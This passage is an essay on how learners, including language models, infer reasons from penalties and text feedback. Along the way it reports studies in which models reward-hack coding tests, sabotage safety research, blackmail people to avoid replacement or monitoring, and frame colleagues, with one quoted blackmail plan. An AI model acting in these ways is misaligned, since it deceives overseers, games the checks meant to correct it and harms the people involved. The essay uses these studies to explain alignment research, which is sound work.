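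## Can a learner infer the reason from the penalty?

Someone who is given a penalty without a reason may still be able to guess the reason, as the employee who found a −1 next to her lie to a customer probably could. A learner that could do this reliably might need only a number, but it would already have to know a good deal to interpret it.

### How a number gets its meaning

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a sign with no natural meaning can come to mean something. In his signalling games, a sender sees what has happened and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both win if the act suits what happened.

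Suppose each reply is either false or rude, with equal probability. A grader sees which fault the reply has and gives it a score of −1 or −2. The assistant sees the score and then either checks its facts or softens its tone.

| Grader's rule | Assistant's rule | How often both win |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for false, −2 for rude | Check facts after −1, soften tone after −2 | Always |
| −2 for false, −1 for rude | Check facts after −2, soften tone after −1 | Always |
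| −1 for either fault | Check facts after −1 | Half the time |

The first two pairs of rules work equally well, so −1 is no better suited to falsehood than −2 is. In the first row, −1 means falsehood only because the grader and the assistant both treat it that way. In the third row, the assistant can't tell from the −1 which fault the grader saw, even if the grader saw it clearly.

The players don't need to agree on a code in advance. Brian Skyrms, who developed Lewis's idea in *Signals* (2010), studied players who begin by choosing at random and become more likely to repeat any choice that led to a win. In this simplest version of the game, they settle on one of the two perfect codes with probability one. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities. A −1 raises the probability of falsehood from 50% to 100% in the first row but leaves it at 50% in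 the third.

An assistant in ordinary training can't infer the reason from the penalty, because the training program responds to every penalty in the same way, by making the reply less likely. But a learner that can choose how to respond doesn't need each penalty to correspond to exactly one reason, because it can also use what it knows about the grader.

### Working back from the penalty

Bayes' rule shows how. The probability that a particular fault was the reason for a penalty is proportional to how likely that fault was to draw a penalty, multiplied by how likely it was to be the reason beforehand:

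P(reason | penalty) ∝ P(penalty | reason) × P(reason)

Suppose a reply is both false and rude. The overseer checks each reply for only one kind of fault, choosing between falsehood and rudeness with equal probability, so exactly one fault drew the penalty. When checking for falsehood, the overseer penalizes false replies 90% of the time. When checking for rudeness, it penalizes rude replies 30% of the time. The probability that falsehood was the reason is then

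(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The assistant can be fairly confident that it should correct the falsehood. But the same −1 would support other conclusions about a different overseer.

| What the assistant knows about the overseer | Probability that falsehood was the reason |
|---|---|
| As above | 75% |
| It penalizes both faults 60% of the time | 50% |
| It penalizes rudeness 90% of the time and falsehood 30% | 25% |
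| It has the original rates, but checks for rudeness nine times in ten | 25% |

The penalty multiplies the odds on falsehood by the ratio of the two rates, which is 3 in the first row. The assistant can make this update only if it already knows the ratio. Even then, the penalty removes about 0.19 bits of the assistant's initial one bit of uncertainty, while a note reading "that was false" would remove all of it.

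The assistant also needs to know how the overseer works. If the overseer checked every reply for both faults, caught each independently at the original rates, and reported that only one had drawn the penalty, there would be about a 95% chance that it was the falsehood. This is because the overseer would probably have caught the falsehood and missed the rudeness, and would very rarely have done the reverse.

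### What people infer from blame

People seem to be good at this kind of reasoning. In one story from *Inference from social evaluation* (Davis, Allen and colleagues, 2025), Andrew does a group project with Amanda and George. The project fails, and Andrew blames George more than Amanda. Participants were then asked which of the two hadn't tried very hard. Suppose Andrew would blame George more 80% of the time if George had been the lazy one, and 30% of the time if Amanda had. If the two were equally likely to be lazy beforehand, Bayes' rule makes it about 73% likely that George was.

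Fifty people read 15 stories of this sort, about ability, effort, knowledge, intention and social roles. On average, they chose the person the researchers had predicted in 13.16 of the 15 stories, whereas guessing would have given 7.5. In one story, two friends failed to answer a text asking for a lift from the airport, and only one had seen it. Most participants inferred that the friend who got more blame had seen the text.

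People can also infer what someone did from how much praise they received. In another experiment, 50 people rated how much praise someone deserved for picking up a coffee for a colleague on the way to work. Their ratings depended mostly on how far the person had gone out of their way, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the total effort of the journey. A different group then learned only whether the praise was low, medium or high, and judged which of two routes the person had taken. When the praise was high and both routes took the same total effort, they favoured the one with a detour.

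These tasks were easier than the refund case because the question included the possible reason, and people only had to decide whom it applied to. If the researchers had asked why Andrew blamed George, the answer would have been less certain. People tend to blame someone more for a failure if that person was very capable or made little effort, so the extra blame could reflect George's talent or his laziness.

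### Rewards and punishments as messages

A learner can infer more from a penalty if the person giving it means it as a message. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing that way after the mentor stops reading his work, though he should have stopped if he only wanted praise. He took the praise as information about what was worth doing and now finds clear writing satisfying in itself.

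To test whether people use rewards to communicate, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, looked for a pattern that would inform a learner who interprets rewards but mislead one who maximises them. Suppose a dog gets a biscuit for every step along the garden path towards the house. If he takes each biscuit to mean "right way", he will end up in the house, but if he just wants biscuits, he will keep turning back so that he can walk towards the house again. A positive reward cycle is a loop like this, which returns the learner to where it started with a net gain. The kind of reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe avoids such cycles.

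In the first experiment, 39 people trained cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house while staying out of a garden. They watched 24 different dogs take one step each on a nine-square grid and responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. They also judged which combinations of responses a dog would like, such as two scoldings followed by two praises. By their own judgments, 36 of the 39 had given feedback with at least one positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the dog back to where it started with a net gain in reward. A dog that went once round the largest loop, through the garden and back to the start, would have earned 1.20 on average, when the maximum reward for a single step was 1.

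Teachers might begin generously and then withdraw their rewards as the learner improves, in which case the loops would stop yielding a reward. The second set of experiments tested this with a dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the teacher did. After the dog had performed perfectly for two days of the game, the largest loop still yielded 0.67 on average. After seven perfect days, it yielded 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that people adjust their rewards, although they still rewarded correct steps along the path.

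The third set is more convincing because the learners responded to the feedback they received. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained one of six computer programs over ten game days. Four of the programs tried to maximise their rewards, and two used Bayes' rule to infer what the teacher wanted. People could teach the whole task to the Bayesian programs. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but they often walked back and forth on it without entering the house.

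Simulated teachers could train all six programs, including the reward maximisers, by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing steps into the garden or backwards along the path. But the human teachers kept rewarding intermediate steps even when a program was exploiting those rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, and the teachers could only praise or scold him.

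A person who scores an assistant's work step by step might well make the same mistake. If the grader gives +1 whenever the assistant looks up the refund policy, meaning "that was sensible", an assistant that maximises reward may learn to look it up again and again.

However, the interpreting programs inferred only what the teacher wanted them to do on each square. A dog could learn to avoid the garden perfectly without learning that its owner cares about the flowers. The teachers also used rewards differently. In the first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A reward meant roughly "that was the right move" from a teacher in the first group and "you're allowed to be there" from one in the second. A learner would have to work out which kind of teacher it had before it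 could interpret the reward.

Punishment may not need to hurt if it works partly as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to be as effective as harmful ones, and sometimes preferred them. People also expected a punishment to teach more when its intention was easier to infer. These expectations could be mistaken, so they are weaker evidence of how much people actually learn from harmless punishments. Still, they suggest a clear difference from training, in which a penalty changes the model's parameters whether or not anyone could make sense of it.

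People who punish also seem to care whether the wrongdoer knows the reason. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes a 2020 study by Molnar and colleagues in which participants could reduce the bonus of someone who had behaved unfairly. Participants were willing to choose a milder punishment if that person would also read the reason for it. They may have doubted that losing the money would be enough to make the reason clear.

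### When the penalty counts against the grader

A learner who gets an unexpected penalty may reasonably conclude that the grader was at fault. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that its grader is hostile and penalizes 90% of all replies, good or bad. Otherwise, the grader is fair and penalizes 90% of bad replies but only 10% of good ones. Bayes' rule gives these results after one penalty:

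| | Reply was bad | Grader is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure assistant, before | 50% | 20% |
| Unsure assistant, after | 78% | 31% |
| Confident assistant, before | 5% | 20% |
| Confident assistant, after | 15% | 62% |

The unsure assistant mostly concludes that its reply was bad, and the confident one mostly concludes that the grader is hostile. The assistant would have good reason to be confident in version C of the refund case, where it accurately reported a false document.

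People's judgments follow much the same pattern. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) asked 358 people about imaginary societies with unfamiliar customs. In one, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Some people knew nothing about daxing but read that Paji cared about justice. On a seven-point scale, they rated daxing 1.28 points more wrong if Paji punished it than if he did nothing, and another 0.61 points more wrong if the punishment was harsh rather than mild. The effect of punishing was about half as large when the story said that Paji didn't particularly care about justice.

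Other people read that daxing was harmless. Punishment barely changed their view of daxing, but it made Paji seem less just and more biased against Tudo. When they read instead that daxing was seriously wrong, punishing it made Paji seem much more just than ignoring it did. In a second study of 535 people, a punishment was more informative about daxing when it came from Tudo's ally than from a competitor, since an ally would normally be reluctant to punish.

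Radkani and Saxe (2023), in an earlier paper also called *What people learn from punishment*, set out a simple model of these judgments. Apart from a scaling constant, the value of a possible punishment to the authority is

U = α_justice × U_justice + α_target × U_target

Here U_justice is highest when the harm done by the punishment matches the wrongness of the act, and U_target is the effect on the person punished, which is more negative for harsher punishments. The two α weights represent how much the authority cares about justice and about that person. The model assumes that authorities usually choose the options they value most. An observer who sees a harsh punishment updates their beliefs about the wrongness of the act and both weights together. The punishment could mean that the act was very wrong or that the authority wanted to hurt the wrongdoer, and the observer needs other knowledge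 to tell which.

The paper also cites research on music piracy from the early 2000s. Among young adults who had never shared music files, those who learned of more severe penalties judged file sharing more unethical. Among those who had shared files, more severe penalties had the opposite effect.

Repeated punishment doesn't always bring people's beliefs closer together. In another of their experiments, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe told one group that daxing was harmful and another that it was harmless, then showed both groups the authority harshly punishing daxing four times. Afterwards, the groups were still 2.0 points apart on how wrong daxing was. They had also moved 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice, though neither started with a firm view on this. A third group, which had no view of daxing but trusted the authority, ended about 0.05 points from the first group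 on how wrong daxing was.

"Daxing" is a made-up word. The people who knew nothing about daxing learned from the punishment that it was wrong, and roughly how wrong, but they couldn't have learned why, because they didn't know what daxing was.

### What the learner must already know

A learner must recognise that someone intended a penalty as a response to its conduct before it can infer the reason. Animals often can't tell why another animal has punished them, and researchers have suggested that this is one reason they rarely teach each other by punishment. A rat that happens to turn round just before food arrives may keep turning round, as if that had produced the food. A learner can make the same mistake if it treats every reward as a response to its last reply, when some come from a faulty grader or are shaping rewards unrelated to wrongdoing.

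The learner also has to share, or at least know, the grader's view of what deserves blame. By the same arithmetic as before, an assistant that wrongly believed its overseer cared mostly about rudeness would become 75% sure that it had been penalized for rudeness rather than for lying. It might then tell the same lie more politely. Praise can also mislead a learner who has the wrong beliefs about the teacher. Ho and colleagues mention research in which people who thought a teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. Presumably they thought the teacher would praise ordinary work only if it was the best they could do.

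A penalty is also harder to interpret when there are more possible reasons for it. Suppose a reply has ten faults, each equally likely to be the one the overseer was checking for, and the overseer penalizes falsehood 90% of the time and each of the other nine faults 30% of the time. After a penalty, falsehood is the most likely reason, but with a probability of only 25%. A short reply to a simple question may have one plausible fault, but a long conversation about a refund could have dozens.

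These conditions explain why the employee who lied can interpret her −1 so easily. She remembers lying, she shares her manager's view of lying, and she can't think of anything else she did wrong. She therefore infers the reason almost entirely from her own knowledge rather than from the number.

The refund case shows why it matters what the learner already knows about its own conduct. Suppose a grader is equally likely to penalize an assistant that lied about a refund, one that misread the policy and one that trusted a false document. The penalty then doesn't distinguish between the three. An assistant that lied may already know it did, but one that misread the policy may be unaware of its mistake. Unless it rereads the policy, it could respond to a −1 by looking for a fault in its tone.

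### Treating a reward function as evidence

Machine learning researchers have applied the same reasoning to whole reward functions. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method called inverse reward design. Designers often write a reward function that works in the situations they have thought of and fails elsewhere. Instead of taking the function literally, a system using this method treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted:

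P(true goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true goal) × P(true goal)

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by their true goals. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and writes rewards for crossing grass and dirt, but forgets about lava, which doesn't appear in the training environment. If the robot takes the rewards literally, it may walk straight through lava when it meets some. If it uses inverse reward design, it recognises that the designer could have written the same rewards even while wanting it to avoid lava, because lava made no difference to its behaviour in training. If it also plans cautiously, it goes round the lava.

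An assistant using inverse reward design would also cope better with the earlier training set in which every false reply left the customer worse off. It would treat avoiding falsehood and avoiding harm as two possible aims. Given the chance to tell the helpful lie about the kettle recall, it could ask what the shop wanted or look for a truthful way to persuade the customer. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, acted on only one interpretation of its rewards and ran to the end of the level.

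Inverse reward design needs someone to supply a list of possible goals and an estimate of how likely each one is. The system also has to be able to examine the reward function, which an assistant in ordinary training can't do. It infers a better reward function, which may still not include the reason the conduct was wrong, since developers who object to lies for different reasons can share the same reward function.

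### When the score is in the prompt

Standard training never shows a language model its score, but developers can put the score in a prompt. The assistant then reads the kettle conversation, its own reply and the words "Score: −1", and can reason about what the grader objected to, using what it knows about shops, lies and manners. An ordinary update involves no such reasoning, but its effect lasts. Whatever the assistant works out from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it or trains on it.

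Language models can use scores in a prompt to improve their answers. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Song, Moeini and colleagues gave a model the same task several times, each time including all its earlier attempts and their numerical scores in the prompt. As these accumulated, the model improved at arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and a simulated science laboratory, although its parameters never changed.

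Mistakes seem harder to learn from than successes. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), Monea, Bosselut and colleagues had models sort texts into categories, such as the topics of bank customers' questions. The prompts showed the models' earlier guesses and whether each was right, but never the correct category when a guess was wrong. The models became much more accurate, but they made poor use of their wrong guesses, and results improved when the researchers left those out of the prompts. This may be partly because a wrong guess rules out only one category when there are dozens. A penalty for misconduct is similarly uninformative if the reply could have been wrong in dozens of ways.

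Neither experiment shows that a model inferred why an attempt had failed. A model can raise its score by imitating its best attempts, just as a student can copy the style of essays that got good marks without understanding what was wrong with the others. Researchers could test this more directly by showing a model a false and rude reply with a score of −1, varying the prompt's description of the grader, and asking why the reply was penalized. If the model interprets the score, it should name whichever fault that grader mostly penalizes as the likely reason. Its next reply would be a less reliable guide, because it could correct both faults without identifying which one was penalized.

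There is some reason to think a capable model would pass. Højmark and colleagues studied a late copy of o3 that adapted its behaviour closely to what it had learned about the grader's preferences, and such a model could probably use the same knowledge to interpret a score. But a model could guess correctly what the grader dislikes without seeing why the customer had a right to the truth.

Version C would be difficult even for a model that reasons perfectly. The assistant reports the refund policy exactly as the document gives it, then receives a reward of −1. Nothing in the conversation shows that the document is false, so the assistant may decide that it was penalised for being too blunt. It could then apologise to the customer for its tone and tell her again that she can't have a refund.

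## What do models learn when words accompany the correction?

A grader who gives the kettle lie −1 could add a sentence: "You told a customer who was owed a refund that there was none." The sentence contains more information than the number, but a model won't necessarily learn more from it. Since 2025, researchers have tested in several ways whether models do.

### One bit per attempt

Suppose a grader only passes or fails each reply, and the assistant passes with probability q. The average information in a grade, measured in bits, is

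H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A pass-or-fail grade carries H(q) bits on average, where q is the assistant's pass rate. H(q) reaches its maximum of 1 when the assistant passes half the time, and falls to 0.47 at a 90% pass rate and 0.08 at 99%. (At 99%, a failure carries 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts.) A grade can't reveal more about any other question than it contains, so on average it supplies at most one bit about why a reply was wrong.

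*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with ordinary training on text, in which a model predicts each token and is then given the right one. A token can supply up to about 16 bits at first, and perhaps 3 bits once the model predicts text well. At 3 bits per token, a ten-token critique would carry about 30 bits. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a single pass or fail gets at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token.

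These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. The one-bit limit applies only to pass-or-fail grades. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

A small signal can change a model's behavior substantially if the model already has most of what it needs. Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to doing it reliably within a few thousand steps, which would be hard to explain if the model had to learn the whole skill from rewards. A pretrained model can already write code, and its training data included a great deal about deceit, carelessness and contempt. Picking one of four equally likely explanations takes only two bits. Most of the bits in a page of text encode details such as exact wording, which may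 be irrelevant to the task.

To convey a reason, feedback has to distinguish it from other possible explanations, and the number of bits is probably not the main obstacle to that. When two explanations predict the same scores, as they did for the game-playing agent that ran past its coin, a few words might separate them even though more scores won't.

### The same reward with different words

Some of the best evidence comes from research on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model might pass coding tests by making the program exit before they run. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of models that had learned such tricks in the company's training environments. The models also misbehaved in ways that nobody had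 rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

The Anthropic researchers then told models during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spread of misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, even in tests that left out the added words. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude.

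Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same effect in an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. In some runs, the prompt included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." After training, models trained with and without this kind of addition cheated nearly every time they could. The researchers then gave them chances to do other kinds of harm, such as blackmailing someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models trained without the addition behaved worse than before, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

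Both cases used the same rule for assigning rewards, so the rule alone did not determine what the models learned. Something similar could happen in the refund case. If a trainer rewards an assistant for denying refunds that customers are owed, the assistant may learn to cheat people generally. But if the prompt explains that the assistant is playing a dishonest shop so that new staff can practise handling complaints, the same rewards for the same denials may teach it much less about how to treat customers.

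However, the words also affected what the models did during training. A model with permission to cheat may start cheating sooner, and once all its attempts at a problem succeed, their advantages are zero and it stops learning from them. The two groups therefore didn't receive the same sequence of rewards. Some of the difference between them could come from the rewards rather than from how the models interpreted the cheating.

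The effect isn't fully reliable either. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment with other open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models learned to cheat, but the cheating led to wider misconduct only inconsistently. They also trained the small Olmo-7B model with six different additions to the prompt, and the highest rates of blackmail and framing came from prompts meant to inoculate. They ran each version only once, and a reduction in inconsistent behavior is hard to measure, so I wouldn't put much weight on how the prompts ranked. But developers can't assume that a sentence of permission will work on every model.

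### Holding the replies fixed

Supervised training avoids the problem of changing attempts because the researchers supply the replies. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 with different prompts on the same answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction in the prompt, the model learned both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish" and the researchers removed this instruction for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

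The same method also limited the spread of misconduct. Training a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated this side effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. Describing the model as one whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a placebo with most of the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

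Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, also found that instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour worked much worse. Small changes in wording could matter. When they tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

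These comparisons show that the meaning of the words matters, not just the presence of extra text. They don't show that the words work by giving the model a reason. Telling a model that it is evil neither justifies nor excuses insecure code. At most, it explains the code by describing the kind of agent that would write it.

Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism, which is that training pushes a model less strongly towards a reply it is already likely to give. For a model with a separate logit for each reply, the push is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the reply's current probability. If the prompt raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so training on the same answer changes the model a fiftieth as much.

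This mechanism depends on what the words mean to the model, though it doesn't require a concept of permission. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations could inoculate the model only after it had learned them.

### When the opposite words have the same effect

A sentence with the opposite meaning often affects a model in the same way as a sentence of permission, which suggests that the model does not understand the permission as permission. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with ordinary conversations. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the biographical examples. Most of the models trained with the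 inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when tested without a prompt, but did so almost every time when tested with the inoculation prompt. Testing them with "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that models often still misbehaved when given a negated version of an inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive suppressed behaviour most strongly when they put the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. The models seem to have learned to misbehave in contexts similar to the inoculation prompt, with similarity depending partly on subject and wording.

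A more ordinary case has the same problem. An earlier study trained models on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a security class. The code was the same as in the harmful version, but the request justified it, and the trained models behaved well on standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues put those questions into a prompt about preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code almost never did. The justification had limited the contexts in which misalignment appeared, but had not entirely removed it.

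Training conditions closer to reinforcement learning led to less misconduct. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers to trivia questions that it had produced itself, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer caused misconduct. The exact training prompt still caused it in 12% of answers, compared with 22% when another model had written the training answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced misconduct under the exact prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. The reasoning typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. This suggests that an explanation attached to each act may work better than one fixed sentence, though the experiments did not include full reinforcement learning.

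### Turning feedback into an update

Inoculation prompts describe the conduct before it happens, while a critique follows a particular attempt and can describe what went wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning discards critiques, but two methods from early 2026 train on them.

Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January, works as follows.

1. The model answers a question.
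2. Its surroundings return some text, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The model rereads its answer with this text in the prompt. It writes nothing new, but the program records how likely each token now seems.
4. The program gives each token an advantage according to how much the feedback changed its probability.
5. Training moves the model, without the feedback, towards the predictions it made with the feedback.

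The advantage of token y_t is

A_t = log [π(y_t | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)]

where x is the question and f is the feedback. It is negative if the token looks worse in light of the feedback.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes the function, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model then rereads its code and flags only a small part of it, without being given a corrected version.

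Earlier, two graders gave the kettle lie −1, one for deceit and one for curtness, and both scores produced the same update. If they commented instead, the feedback might affect two of the assistant's choices like this:

| Choice | Probability before | After "She was owed a refund" | After "Too curt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with "No" | 0.50 | 0.05 (advantage −2.3) | 0.45 (−0.1) |
| Stops after one sentence | 0.80 | 0.80 (0) | 0.20 (−1.4) |

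The first grader's comment mostly discourages the denial, while the second grader's mostly discourages stopping so soon. The content of the criticism now affects which parameters change.

On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy with the Qwen3-8B model, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO that used only scores. It matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. But some of this advantage may not come from explanations of failure. Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the only outside feedback was a score. The model reread its failed attempts alongside one of its own successful ones, and SDPO still outperformed GRPO, 70.2% to 66.6%. A good example can evidently help even without a statement of what was wrong. Shen and colleagues also found that the method can credit stock phrases as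 well as the choices that mattered.

### Learning to do without the critic

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies critiques that are available during training but not afterwards. The sales assistant is in the same situation, since no grader will comment on its conversations with real customers. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), has two versions.

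In the first, the model makes an attempt, reads a critique and tries again. The program then trains it to produce the second attempt from the original question alone. The advantage is the second attempt's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so a successful second attempt has an advantage of +0.75. If the program compared the second attempts only with one another, every advantage would be zero when the critiques helped all of them succeed, and the model would learn nothing from them.

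The second version trains the model to predict the critic's words from a question and an attempted answer, alongside the usual training on rewards. An assistant trained this way would learn to produce "You told a customer who was owed a refund that there was none" when it read the lie about the kettle.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with critiques from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and tested it without any critiques.

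| Task | Before training | Scores only (GRPO) | Learns from second attempts | Predicts critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on the puzzles and small on mathematics. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge that the small model lacked, since the critic was a far bigger model. But a further test shows that the content of the critiques also mattered. The first version of the method did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. The model still had a second attempt and a verdict in words, but no explanation of what was wrong.

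The mistakes corrected in these tasks are not moral faults. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about people who always tell the truth and people who always lie, but a critique of a wrong solution is about a faulty inference, not the ethics of lying. In code and mathematics, an explanation succeeds if the next answer is correct. Story writing is closer to the refund case because no test can settle which story is better, but a dull story still doesn't wrong anyone.

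The two versions also treat reasons differently. Suppose one critic tells the assistant that it deceived the customer, and another warns that the lie will lead to a complaint. Both critiques might produce the same second attempt, "You can return it within thirty days." In the first version, the model is trained on that attempt, so the critic's reason affects what it learns only if it changes the attempt. Training the model to predict the critiques themselves preserves the difference between them. But a model that has learned to criticise lies may still tell them.

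### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked at misconduct itself. It started from tests in which a model, acting on its own inside an imaginary company, could benefit from blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of trials on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant facing similar temptations and not giving in. Although the examples closely resembled the tests, its rate of misconduct fell only to 15%. They then produced new examples in the same kinds of situation with an added instruction to think carefully about matters such as honesty and established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant in these examples also behaved well, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its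 choice. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice before its final rewrite | – | 19% |

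The advice examples are the most impressive. In them, a user asks the assistant what to do when breaking a norm or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal. The assistant itself faces no temptation and has no opportunity for blackmail. Yet training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of close imitations of the tests, using one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

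Sonnet 4's explanations changed too. Models that chose blackmail often treated it as a means to an end. One wrote that the "most effective approach" would be to use what it knew about an engineer's affair. After training on the advice, the model described the same plan as manipulative, objected to violating someone's privacy for personal gain, wrote that it would be putting its own survival first, and questioned whether such an AI could deserve trust. These responses cover all four parts of blame's content, from the act itself to what it would mean for others.

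The examples differed in more than their reasons, so the reasons may not have made the difference that the title suggests. An instruction to heed honesty and rules may improve many things about a reply besides its reasoning. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the company's constitution for the model as closely as possible. Leaving that step out raised the misconduct rate from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting probably improved the reasons, but it could also have changed the advice, its tone or its thoroughness. When Kutasov and colleagues cut all the datasets to 8,000 examples, the results were similar, so the number of examples does not explain the gap. They did not compare good conduct supported by good reasons with the same conduct supported by bad ones.

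They also found that more variety in training can help a model apply what it learns more widely, even without reasons. In reinforcement learning on harmful requests, they added descriptions of software tools that were useless for the task and made the instructions more varied. The model then improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

Most of the comparisons used supervised training. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same sets of prompts in reinforcement learning, "with appropriately aligned rewards with similar effects", but they give no figures. If this holds generally, it counts against any claim that reasons must reach the model as text. A judge that scored ethical reasoning highly could encourage it with numbers alone. Similarly, judges rewarded for matching human criticisms learned to list more of them. The person or system calculating the score would still need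 access to the reasons.

### Explaining the rules beforehand

Developers can also supply the reasons before they correct anything. In model spec midtraining, they add a stage between pretraining and the usual training on conversations, where they train the model on many invented documents about how it should behave and why. The two copies of Llama that learned different lessons from the same cheese preferences were trained this way.

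Li and colleagues also tried this on misconduct, in tests where an AI agent learns that a company may replace it and has a chance to prevent that by doing harm. Their documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Training on documents and then on conversations cut the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations alone, even with written reasoning, cut the rates only to 48% and 14%.

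The documents seemed mainly to reduce the number of examples the models needed. With them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same level of conduct. But Qwen3-32B did nearly as well without the documents once it had trained on enough conversations with written reasoning, up to 80,000. This fits the argument from contrasting cases. A large enough set of examples can rule out most of the wrong lessons, and an explanation can rule them out with fewer examples.

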